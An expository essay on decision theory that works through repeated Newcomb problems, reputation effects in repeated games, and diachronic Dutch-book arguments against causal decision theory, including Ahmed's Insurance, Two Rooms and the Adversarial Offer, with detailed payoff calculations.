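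Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st of 1,000 competitors should do if the first 100 all entered the market and the chain store fought every one. By backward induction, she should still enter because the chain won't fight, but that prediction has already failed 100 times. A forecaster who had seen the agent one-box 100 times in a row would have the same reason to doubt a theory that predicts two-boxing.

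Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem. The player assigns a probability to each later move, including the other players' moves, and works backwards. With the usual amounts of money, an agent that follows this advice should one-box if doing so raises the probability of a full box in the next round by more than 0.1 percentage points. The agent would need to be extraordinarily sure of how the forecaster reasons to think the effect is smaller than that.

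### How a small doubt restores the incentive

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt among competitors about the chain is enough for its reputation to matter. In their version, a competitor gets 0 by staying out, b by entering if the chain gives way, and b − 1 by entering if the chain fights, where 0 < b < 1. Competitors believe there is a small probability p that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. A weak chain also has reason to fight, because giving way even once would reveal that it is weak.

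With n competitors left, counting the current one, that competitor stays out if p exceeds bⁿ. If p is 10% and b is 1/2, then b⁴ is 6.25% and b³ is 12.5%. Only the last three competitors consider entering, however many towns there are. When the first of these three enters, a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. If it does fight, Bayes's rule raises p to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25.

This equals b², so the weak chain's mixture of fighting and giving way leaves the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

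The same method works for repeated Newcomb problems. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is a committed one-boxer, who one-boxes in every round regardless of the consequences. She is paid for accuracy, so she forecasts one-boxing when she thinks it more likely than two-boxing, which makes b equal to 1/2. In the corresponding equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own), when n rounds are left, she fills the box if her probability that the agent is committed exceeds (1/2)ⁿ.

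Since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8%, a causal agent with no such commitment one-boxes in each of the first 993 rounds of a 1,000-round game and finds the box full each time. If the forecaster had been certain that the agent was an ordinary causal decision theorist, all of those boxes would have been empty, so the forecaster's 1% doubt is worth more than $990 million to the agent.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-run player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see all earlier play. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the long-run player always using the strategy it would most like to commit to. If the long-run player is patient enough, it then earns almost as much in every equilibrium as it would by committing to that strategy.

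Wolitzky's version of the proof shows why. Suppose the agent always one-boxes and a new forecaster reads its record each round. Whenever a forecaster thinks two-boxing more likely, seeing the agent one-box at least doubles the probability forecasters assign to its being a committed one-boxer. If that probability starts at 1%, six doublings take it to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%. The agent therefore finds at most six empty boxes, however long the game lasts and whatever other kinds of agent the forecasters consider possible. Over 1,000 rounds it earns at least $994 million. The forecasters come to expect one-boxing, though they may never become convinced that the agent is committed to it.

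These results depend on what forecasters think possible. Wolitzky notes that competitors who give a small probability to the chain always sharing the market will behave just as they did without that doubt. Levine and Fudenberg's argument also depends on opponents caring only about the current round. A single forecaster who cared about later rounds might suspect that the agent would one-box only until she started to trust it and then change its behaviour in a way that harmed her, and no number of one-boxings would rule this out.

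A reputation may also wear away when opponents observe the agent's acts imperfectly, according to a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that Wolitzky describes. Once an agent has a good reputation, one lapse hardly changes what others expect, so the agent lapses from time to time. Over a long enough game, these lapses reveal that it isn't committed. Liu and Skrzypacz found that reputation may instead move in cycles if opponents can see only the last few rounds. The agent exploits its opponents whenever the visible part of its record is clean, then slowly regains their trust. A borrower whose missed payments disappear from her credit file after a few years has a similar incentive.

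### Is Newcomb's problem a repeated game in disguise?

Schmidt-Petri holds that Nozick's description is ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. If so, one-boxers and two-boxers are giving correct answers to different questions. This is partly right, since a causal agent often should one-box when predictors learn from its record, and people used to repeated dealings might carry that habit over to a single choice.

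But the history Nozick describes doesn't give the agent the reason to one-box that repetition can. His predictor has often been right about the agent's earlier choices and about other people's choices when they faced the boxes. This shows that the predictor is reliable, but not that the agent will face further rounds, and a causal agent gains by one-boxing only if it can still influence later forecasts. The agent in round ten of the copying game also has a long history with the predictor, and it should two-box.

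Indefinite repetition isn't enough either. Against the predictor that uses the whole record, the agent stops one-boxing after round 20. Against a forecaster paid for accuracy, the agent's best choice depends on which equilibrium the players are in. She might forecast one-boxing until the agent first two-boxes, and two-boxing in every later round. The agent then does best to one-box if d is at least 0.001. In another equilibrium, she forecasts two-boxing in every round and the agent always two-boxes, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

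Manea's *Reputation* gives the general result behind this, a folk theorem. If everyone knows the structure of the game and the long-run player is patient enough, a wide range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium. So game theory allows one-boxing in the indefinitely repeated game but doesn't require it.

Schmidt-Petri draws on results about repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He connects these to Newcomb's problem through Lewis's view that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, with each prisoner's act serving as a forecast of the other's. Not every Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, points to versions in which two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing form an equilibrium, but the agent and the predictor would both prefer one-boxing and a forecast of one-boxing.

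A forecaster paid only for accuracy has no such preference, because she earns the same for either correct forecast. She also has no incentive to forecast two-boxing for an agent she expects to one-box, unlike a prisoner, who gains by betraying a loyal partner. So results about repeated prisoner's dilemmas don't automatically apply to her. The reputation results fit her better, because they assume only that opponents respond as well as they can to what they expect.

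Repetition can also leave the original puzzle unchanged, as an example from Leslie (1991) shows. His player has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could. Each time, a note in the opaque box has correctly stated what he did. A predictor that relied on his record would be wrong about half the time when he really chose at random, so this one must get its information elsewhere. If each forecast matches only the choice made in its own round, one-boxing now doesn't affect what the box contains in later rounds. A causal agent would therefore two-box on the next occasion even with another 20,000 to come, while an evidential agent would one-box.

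Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers an explanation of one-boxing that doesn't involve repetition. She suggests that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma appeals to people because the two players have the power to bring about together an outcome they agree on. People may then assume, naturally but unjustifiably, that they share such a power with Newcomb's predictor.

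An experiment could test these explanations against each other. If Schmidt-Petri is right about the source of the intuition, fewer people should one-box when told firmly that they will never see the boxes again. Hurley's explanation does not predict this drop, because the imagined partnership with the predictor needs only one round.

### How well does a record predict people?

The online rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention is far less accurate than Newcomb's predictor. Its reported record works out to a win rate of about 62%, excluding ties. If a third of all rounds were ties, it forecast the human's move correctly about 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Over millions of rounds, luck can't plausibly explain an advantage of that size.

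The figure is an average over everyone who played, so it doesn't show how predictable any one person is. People who play a free online game may also take less care than they would with money at stake. A player who chose each move by rolling a die would bring the program's success rate down to a third, however much data it had.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a hard test, because its players want to be unpredictable. An agent facing a predictor that copies its last choice wants the predictor to predict one-boxing, and can make it do so by one-boxing again. That predictor was right eight times out of nine without any insight into the agent's psychology, because the agent had a financial reason to repeat its choice.

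A causal agent can have reason to one-box even if the predictor learns only slightly from its past choices. If one-boxing now raises the chance of a full box in the next round from 50% to 51%, the agent gives up $1,000 for an expected gain of $10,000.

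## What if the forecast was made before the first choice?

If a predictor seals all its forecasts before the first choice, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes in every round of Newcomb's problem. Each choice is evidence that the opaque boxes in later rounds are empty, but two-boxing is still rational by CDT's standards, and the agent never has to bet on that evidence.

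A causal agent runs into trouble when a later choice depends on what an earlier one revealed about the forecast. *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) explains that the agent ignores what an act reveals about a sealed forecast while choosing that act, but uses the evidence afterwards. Someone can exploit this change by offering the agent one deal before it and another after it. Philosophers call such a series of offers a diachronic Dutch book if the agent finds each offer acceptable at the time but the series guarantees a loss. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is wrong because an agent who follows it is guaranteed to lose in some sequences.

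### Ahmed's Insurance

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives an example called Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box holds $10, and the agent can take either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday, a reliable predictor forecast this choice. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and a $50 debt if it forecast two-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must make one of two bets. Betting that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows this setup from the start.

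| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then bet that the forecast was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One-box, then bet that the forecast was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet that the forecast was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Two-box, then bet that the forecast was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

In the two middle rows, the bet cancels the uncertainty about the box. An agent that one-boxes and bets against the forecast either collects $50 and loses $25 on the bet, or pays $50 and wins $75 on the bet, so it gains $25 in both cases.

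Suppose the forecast is 90% likely to be right whichever option the agent takes, and that before choosing, the agent thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely. At the second stage, betting that the forecast was right is worth

0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = $15,

and the opposite bet loses $15 on average. CDT and EDT both recommend betting that the forecast was right, as they would at any reliability above 75%. Allowing the agent to decline both bets wouldn't change this, since declining is worth nothing.

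At the first stage, the agent foresees this bet. Two-boxing will then cost it $15 for certain. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth

0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × (−125) = −$25.

So CDT recommends two-boxing, and the agent loses $15 whatever the box contains, even if the forecast was wrong in this round. One-boxing and betting the other way would have guaranteed it $25.

The −$25 comes entirely from the bet, because the opaque box is worth nothing on average when its contents are at even odds. The agent's choice can't change the forecast, but it does determine whether the forecast was right. A causal agent that thinks the two forecasts equally likely therefore gives each option a 50% chance of making the forecast right, so it expects to lose $25 on the coming bet. Two-boxing carries the same expected loss but adds the $10 in the transparent box. Once the agent has chosen, it thinks the same bet has a 90% chance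 of winning, although all it has learned is what it chose.

### When a causal agent escapes the loss

The recommendation to two-box depends on the agent's opinion about the box. Let q be its probability that the opaque box holds the debt. With the bet still to come, one-boxing is worth

75(1 − q) − 125q = 75 − 200q.

This exceeds −15 when q is below 45%. A causal agent that starts with q in that range will one-box, bet that the forecast was right and avoid the sure loss.

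But the agent's opinion about the box follows from its opinion about itself. If x is its probability of one-boxing, then

q = 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x,

so q is below 45% only if the agent thinks it more than 56.25% likely to one-box. An agent that is sure it will one-box puts the debt at 10% and values one-boxing at $55. One that is sure it will two-box puts the debt at 90% and values one-boxing at −$105. Both options are therefore ratifiable, which means that each still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure of choosing it.

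The outcome therefore depends on where deliberation begins. An agent that starts at x = 50% and revises its opinion as it deliberates finds two-boxing slightly better. It then becomes more confident that it will two-box, takes this as a sign that the box holds the debt, and finds two-boxing better still. An agent that starts at 60% values one-boxing at −$9, which is better than −$15, so it moves toward one-boxing. An agent that ignored the coming bet would two-box for the extra $10 at any value of x, and then always lose $15.

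### What EDT recommends

An evidential agent uses the probabilities it would have after each act, so it values one-boxing, followed by a bet that the forecast was right, at

0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × (−125) = $55.

Two-boxing is worth −$15, because the agent would make the same bet afterwards. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, whatever the agent initially thinks it will do.

This agent also passes over the guaranteed $25, accepting a 10% chance of losing $125 for a 90% chance of winning $75. That is reasonable for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. Causal decision theorists will notice that two-boxing and then betting that the forecast was wrong pays $60 more than the evidential agent's sequence in both columns of the table. As in Newcomb's problem, this does not sway an evidential agent, because it would expect to lose $45 if it two-boxed and made that bet.

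The two theories fail in different ways, though. Spencer calls an agent diachronically exploited if it makes a sequence of choices that guarantees one sum when another available sequence guarantees a larger one. The causal agent that two-boxes is exploited in this sense, but the evidential agent isn't, because its sequence doesn't guarantee any particular sum.

### Two stages of one agent

Spencer rejects CDT on other grounds (his own case against it, Two Rooms, concerns an agent that pays to avoid a predicted choice), but he thinks the causal agent's sure loss here isn't irrational. He treats the two stages as players in a game. In each cell below, the first figure is the causal value of the sequence at the first stage, when the agent thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely. The second is its value at the second stage, after the agent has updated on its first act.

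| | Bet that the forecast was right | Bet that the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Two-box | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

At the first stage, two-boxing is better by $10 whichever bet follows. At the second, betting that the forecast was right is better whichever boxes the agent took. But one-boxing and then betting against the forecast is worth $25 to each stage, which is more than the result they reach. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer argues that two stages of one person can each act rationally and both end up worse off, just as two people can.

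The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only if the agent's initial probability for the debt is between 45% and 55%. Above 55%, the agent would one-box at the first stage if it could count on betting against the forecast later, but it can't, so two-boxing and the sure loss remain the only equilibrium.

Ahmed had anticipated part of this defence. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* starts from a principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing: you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed holds that anything supporting this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences. A causal agent violates the principle for sequences, since in Ahmed's Insurance it knows in advance of a sequence that would leave it $40 better off. He therefore argues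 that causal decision theorists have no good reason to insist on the principle in Newcomb's problem either.

The post replies that the single-act principle is about making the most of what you can control now. Nobody would apply it to two prisoners who both defect, because neither could have brought about the better joint outcome alone. Similarly, an agent at the first stage can't make its later bet.

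This reply explains how the loss comes about, but the comparison with two prisoners is imperfect because prisoners want different things. Here both stages want the same total amount of money, and the second stage remembers everything the first one knew. They disagree only about how likely the forecast is to be right. Before the first choice, the agent assigns a 50% probability to the box containing $50, which is an average of the 90% it would reach by one-boxing and the 10% it would reach by two-boxing. A causal agent uses that average to evaluate both options, even though it knows that its probability will be either 90% or 10% once it has chosen.

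### Does the agent have a special perspective?

Ahmed traces CDT's losses to an idea he considers mistaken, that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which evidence that any observer can see is either irrelevant or invisible.

A friend who knows everything the agent knows and watches it choose would expect it to earn $55 on average if it one-boxes and to lose $15 on average if it two-boxes. Once the agent has chosen, it agrees with her. A causal agent values one-boxing at −$25 only while it is choosing.

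A causal decision theorist can answer that the friend is predicting and the agent is deciding. Her $55 reflects the fact that one-boxers have usually received the better box, but one-boxing won't turn a debt into $50. This answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would recommend two-boxing whatever she saw. In Ahmed's Insurance, a friend who had seen inside the box and knew which bet was coming would recommend one-boxing if she had seen $50 and two-boxing if she had seen the debt. The agent can't work out her advice in advance, so it has to rely on its own probabilities, which depend on what it expects itself to do.

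Some philosophers hold that the evidence is unavailable to the agent, because deliberating agents should treat their acts as independent of the past. On that view, even EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses the best argument Ahmed could find for this view. Its premise is that "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are the same question during deliberation. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in, which is evidence that she will give in again but no reason to do so. According to the argument, if the past has no bearing on what she should do, it also has no bearing, from her point of view, on what she will do.

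Ahmed replies that "I will" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by such evidence. Schwarz doubts that the two questions are the same, since an agent that doesn't trust its own rationality may expect to do what it shouldn't. Both agree that deliberating agents needn't ignore such evidence. That leaves defenders of CDT with the more usual position that an agent can see the connection between its act and the forecast but should give it no weight when choosing.

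### A version of CDT that picks the better equilibrium

Schwarz thinks a causal agent can avoid the sure loss without becoming an evidential agent. He uses another of Ahmed's cases, Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor predicted that the agent would press it, and earns $1 otherwise. Not pressing earns nothing. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. Pressing and then betting loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. Ahmed claims that CDT recommends this sequence to any agent that is more than 50% confident that the predictor had predicted pressing.

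Schwarz asks whether the 70% is the agent's probability at the start of deliberation or at the end. An agent that begins at 70% has no reason to stay there, since its opinion about the forecast should change along with its opinion about what it will do. He looks for equilibria, states of mind in which no option looks better than what the agent is inclined to do. If the predictor can foresee even how an undecided agent will end up acting, there seem to be three. An agent settled on pressing expects to lose $0.50, one settled on not pressing expects to gain $0.50, and one perfectly undecided expects to break even. Schwarz holds that a rational agent settles on the best equilibrium, which here is not pressing.

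The same rule works in Ahmed's Insurance. Of the two ratifiable options, one-boxing is worth $55 to an agent settled on one-boxing, while two-boxing is worth −$15 to an agent settled on two-boxing. The agent should therefore one-box, even if it began by expecting to two-box. An agent following this rule still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing isn't ratifiable.

The drawback is that the agent again relies on evidence about the forecast when comparing equilibria. Schwarz himself says in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that one equilibrium is better than another because it carries better news about the options the agent has been given. Ahmed could fairly ask why such news should count here if it is irrelevant everywhere else. The rule also runs into difficulties when the agent can decide by tossing a coin.

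Schwarz's "permissive CDT" accepts any equilibrium, so it seems to allow the sure loss, but he suggests that even this version may avoid it. Suppose the agent is confident that it will press the button and that the predictor foresaw this. If it didn't press, it might still believe that the predictor had forecast pressing, conclude that the forecast was wrong, and decline the bet. Not pressing would then pay $0, which is better than losing $0.50, so pressing wouldn't be an equilibrium.

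Applied to Ahmed's Insurance, this reasoning removes the bad equilibrium but takes the good one with it. An agent sure that it will two-box would think that, if it one-boxed instead, it would still believe in the debt and bet against the forecast. That would bring it a certain $25, so two-boxing isn't ratifiable. Now take an agent sure that it will one-box. If it two-boxed instead, it would still be 90% confident of the $50 and would again bet against the forecast, for an expected

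0.9 × 135 + 0.1 × (−65) = $115.

That is more than $55, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable either. The agent avoids the argument for a sure loss but no longer has a stable choice. Schwarz's rule of settling on the best equilibrium seems the more useful defence, but it works only if the agent would keep trusting the forecast whatever it chose.

### Bets placed before and during a decision

Ahmed's Insurance relies on carefully chosen payoffs. Abram Demski argued in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a similar loss is possible whenever an act's causal expected value differs from its expected value conditional on the act. He published a revised version of the argument in 2020.

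Suppose an agent gives act a some positive probability P(a). Write C(a) for the causal expected value of the act, E(a) for the conditional one, and suppose E(a) is larger. The revised argument then has three steps:

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a contract that is void unless the agent does a. If it does, the contract pays the amount by which the actual outcome exceeds C(a), and the agent owes the shortfall if the outcome is lower. The contract is worth P(a) × (E(a) − C(a)) to the agent, which is positive, so the agent will buy it at some small price 2d.
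2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d. The agent now uses causal expectations. If it considers doing a, the contract is worth C(a) − C(a), or nothing. If it considers any other act, the contract is void.
3. Selling therefore looks better alongside every act. The agent sells, and has lost d for nothing.

If E(a) is smaller than C(a), the bookmaker reverses the contract's payments and the rest of the argument is the same.

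Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% reliable, and an agent that thinks itself equally likely to one-box or two-box. It gives the million a probability of 50%, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 causally and $990,000 conditionally. At one-thousandth of the full stakes, the contract pays the agent $500 if it one-boxes and finds the million, and costs it $500 if it one-boxes and finds nothing. Before the decision the contract is worth

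0.5 × (0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 500) = $245.

The agent buys the contract for $100. While deciding which boxes to take, it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty whatever it does, so the contract seems worthless and the agent sells it for $50. It loses $50 on the two trades whichever boxes it takes.

Demski argues only that an agent's causal and conditional expectations should agree, which is a weaker claim than that EDT is correct. He intends it to apply to any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a diachronic Dutch book differently, by extending a single choice in which CDT already loses money on average.

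### Objections to the general argument

The bookmaker's ability to exploit the agent depends largely on the assumption that the agent gives the act a positive probability. A causal agent that knows it follows CDT knows that it will two-box in Newcomb's problem, so it won't pay anything for a contract on one-boxing. When an agent is certain that it will perform an act, the two expectations for that act coincide, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. The possible gains also shrink as the agent gets closer to certainty. If the agent in the example thought itself only 1% likely to one-box, the corresponding contract would be worth about $9.70 instead of $245.

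Demski replies that realistic agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents who don't always follow it. The issue doesn't arise in Ahmed's Insurance. An agent certain that it will two-box puts the probability of the debt at 90% and takes the same $15 loss, provided it would trust the forecast after either act.

A critic of Demski's argument asked where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent always intends to two-box, but its hand slips one time in a hundred and it takes only one box. It buys the contract, then decides to two-box and sell. When its hand slips, it one-boxes without selling, and the contract pays out at the favourable odds the agent bought it at, so a loss isn't guaranteed. Demski grants that this agent may avoid the loss, but he distinguishes the agent's own procedure from the theory's advice. He argues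 that CDT still recommends the losing trades, even if a particular agent doesn't make them.

The argument also assumes that the bets don't affect anything else. A contract that pays only if the agent one-boxes might give the agent a reason to one-box, and an agent that foresaw this would value the contract differently. Demski answers that the stakes can be small enough not to change the decision, and that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption.

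In an example from the discussion, an agent slightly prefers the left path to the right, and would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had damaged it. Going right causes a loss of 10 units of utility, but the agent's expected loss conditional on going right is 1,010, nearly all of it from the damage. If a bet were large enough to tempt the agent to the right, going right would be sensible and no longer a sign of damage. Demski's bets for this case extract less than a millionth of a unit. The example is also awkward for his conclusion because most people would say that the agent should decide by the 10 units and disregard the 1,010, since going right wouldn't cause the damage.

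Another objection is that the agent has a good reason to change its mind, because it has learned which act it is about to take. Demski points out that the agent receives no new information between the two offers, since considering an act isn't the same as learning that one will perform it. New information wouldn't justify the trades anyway. An agent may sensibly buy a contract and sell it at a loss after bad news, but it shouldn't buy one that it knows it will sell at a loss whatever it learns.

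If the agent foresees that it will sell for $50 what it is about to buy for $100, it can refuse to buy. In Demski's original version, refusing doesn't solve the problem, because the second deal is offered whether or not the agent accepted the first. In the Newcomb example, the bookmaker would pay the agent $50 during the decision to take the opposite side of the contract, even if it had bought nothing earlier. A causal agent would accept, because at that moment the contract seems worthless. Beforehand, though, it regards taking that side for $50 as an expected loss of $195. It would lose nothing by refusing both deals, but it knows that it will accept the second. Buying the contract for $100 cancels the risk and limits the loss to $50, so foresight now gives the agent a reason to buy.

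*When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* asks which setting and assumptions would turn the original sketch into a general theorem, and whether it fails in any interesting cases. The agent with the slipping hand appears to be one such case.

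## Why would an agent pay to avoid a choice that has been predicted?

In Ahmed's Insurance, the predictor forecast the agent's first choice, and the loss came from what that choice revealed. A causal agent can also lose money when the predictor forecasts only the later choice and the earlier choice is just a chance to avoid the later one. The agent will then pay to avoid a situation that it could have left for free.

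### The Adversarial Offer

The later choice is already a problem for CDT on its own. In the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer devised, a seller has two closed boxes that cost $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller forecast what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this, cares only about money, and for now has no way of choosing at random that she couldn't foresee. After subtracting the price, the payoffs are:

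| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money unless she forecast box 1, so the chance that it does is p₀ + p₂. The chance for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

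(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, and under CDT buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

So CDT tells the buyer to buy a box, whatever he believes about the forecast.

Under EDT, the buyer takes into account that if he buys a box, the seller probably foresaw it and left that box empty. Either purchase is worth

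0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25,

and EDT recommends declining. The seller earns 25 cents on an average sale. A causal buyer comes to agree with her figure as soon as he has paid, because he then updates on his own choice.

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they never had a chance at the million and that they still left with more money than they brought. A buyer who could have kept his dollar can't say this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that other people also have a financial reason to put causal agents in the buyer's position, while nobody has a financial reason to set up Newcomb's problem.

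Declining is never the best option, because some box pays $2 in every column of the table, but this doesn't show that the buyer should buy. A causal decision theorist can point out that a friend who had looked inside the boxes would always tell the buyer to buy. However, the friend would also tell him which box to buy, and he doesn't know that. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell which of two drugs will cure a patient and which will kill him does well to prescribe a third that only relieves the symptoms, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three.

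### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the buyer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to forecast his answer to this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to declining the boxes on Tuesday.

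A causal buyer knows on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. Because he isn't choosing a box yet, he treats the purchase like any other future event and considers what it would reveal about the forecast. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, so he pays $0.20 to avoid the choice. This is a certain loss of $0.20, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

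Suppose the buyer thinks on Monday that he is equally likely to buy either box. The purchase is worth −$0.25 to him on Monday, at least $0.50 on Tuesday while he is choosing, and −$0.25 again once he has paid. Yet he learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and the moment of choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent will pay to bind itself only until the predictor examines it, because after that it can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

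Paying the fee is sensible if the buyer expects to choose badly on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay it. Similarly, a gambler who knows he will bet whatever money he carries has good reason to pay for a safe. So the dispute is about whether buying a box on Tuesday is rational.

The order of the offers matters, because if the seller instead sold a box first and then charged a small fee to undo the sale, a causal buyer might foresee that he would pay to undo it and so not buy. The certain loss also doesn't depend on the seller knowing more than the buyer, since an outside predictor could fill the boxes and the seller need never look inside. If it did, the scheme would be an unfair test of the buyer's rationality.

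### Two Rooms

Spencer develops a similar case into an argument that doesn't rely on the loss of money alone. It starts from the Frustrater, a problem he and Ian Wells introduced. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, divided according to a reliable predictor's forecast.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
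| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Since the boxes always contain $100 in total, their causal values add up to $100, and at least one is worth $50 or more. So CDT never recommends the envelope.

In Two Rooms, the agent first chooses between Room 1, where it receives $35, and Room 2, where it faces the Frustrater. The predictor has already forecast what the agent would do if it entered Room 2. A causal agent knows it would take one of the boxes there. If the predictor is almost perfect, that box will almost certainly be empty, so entering Room 2 is worth close to nothing.

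Spencer also works out a case with a weaker predictor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that A contains the $100, a 40% chance that B does, and a 20% chance that each contains $50. If one box contains the whole $100, the agent has only a 20% chance of taking that box. Entering Room 2 is then worth

0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = $26.

That is still less than $35, so the agent chooses Room 1 and in effect pays $5 to avoid a room where it could have picked up $40.

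According to Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount. A decision guarantees $40 if the agent knows that a particular option would yield $40. It forces $35 if the agent knows that every option would yield $35. The reasoning is that a forced $40 is better than a forced $35, and that adding other options can't make the decision worse for an agent who will choose well among them. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so a rational agent prefers Room 2.

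The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. Spencer imagines having a brain lesion that makes him pick one of the worst options. He would then be wise to accept less money and fewer options. The principle also assumes that the agent's desires won't change and that the agent won't forget anything.

Spencer agrees that an agent certain to follow CDT in Room 2 is right to avoid the room. He thinks the agent's fault is its disposition to pass over the envelope. He argues that a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from its own choices, so an agent that does need it isn't perfectly rational, and CDT can't be the correct theory of rationality.

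He doesn't draw this conclusion from every case in which a causal agent could have secured more money. In Ahmed's Insurance, the two stages of the agent disagree about how much each sequence is worth, so both can act rationally and end up worse off, as two players can in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Two Rooms, the stages agree. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, both stages value entering Room 2 and taking a box at $50, entering Room 2 and taking the envelope at $40, and choosing Room 1 at $35. Disagreement between the stages therefore can't explain why the agent ends up choosing Room 1, which both rank last.

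A causal decision theorist may object that the agent chooses a room using the $26, which reflects what its later act would reveal, rather than the $50. That describes the agent's reasoning correctly but doesn't defend it. The agent still has to explain why it should now pay to prevent a choice that it will regard as rational and will make with no new information about the boxes. A causal decision theorist also can't easily reject the Guaranteed Principle, which Spencer compares to the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing, though one-boxers have more reason to be suspicious of it.

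### How accurate must the seller be?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs very little accuracy, in reply to the objection that no one could forecast a causal agent's choices well enough to set up these cases. A causal buyer will buy one of two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + e and puts x dollars in each box that she expects him to leave.

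The buyer gives at least one box a 50% chance or better of containing the prize, so he is sure to buy if x/2 is more than 1, which means that x is above $2. On average he wins (1/2 − e)x from a $1 purchase, and he loses money if this is less than 1. The seller can therefore profit from any prize between

$2 and $2/(1 − 2e).

| Seller's accuracy | Profitable prizes | Example prize | Least that CDT expects from the better box | Buyer's average result |
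|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | +1 cent | −1 cent |
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | +5 cents | −5.5 cents |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | +50 cents | −25 cents |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | +50 cents | −70 cents |

At 55% accuracy, the buyer would pay up to 5.5 cents on Monday to avoid the sale.

Forecasts this accurate exist. The online rock-paper-scissors program seems to predict about 41% of its opponents' moves correctly, with three moves to choose from. A seller with the same accuracy could offer three boxes and put $1.60 in each of the two she expects the buyer to leave. At least one box has at least a two-thirds chance of containing money, so CDT values buying it at about 7 cents or more after the $1 price. On average, the buyer loses $1 − 0.59 × $1.60, or about 6 cents.

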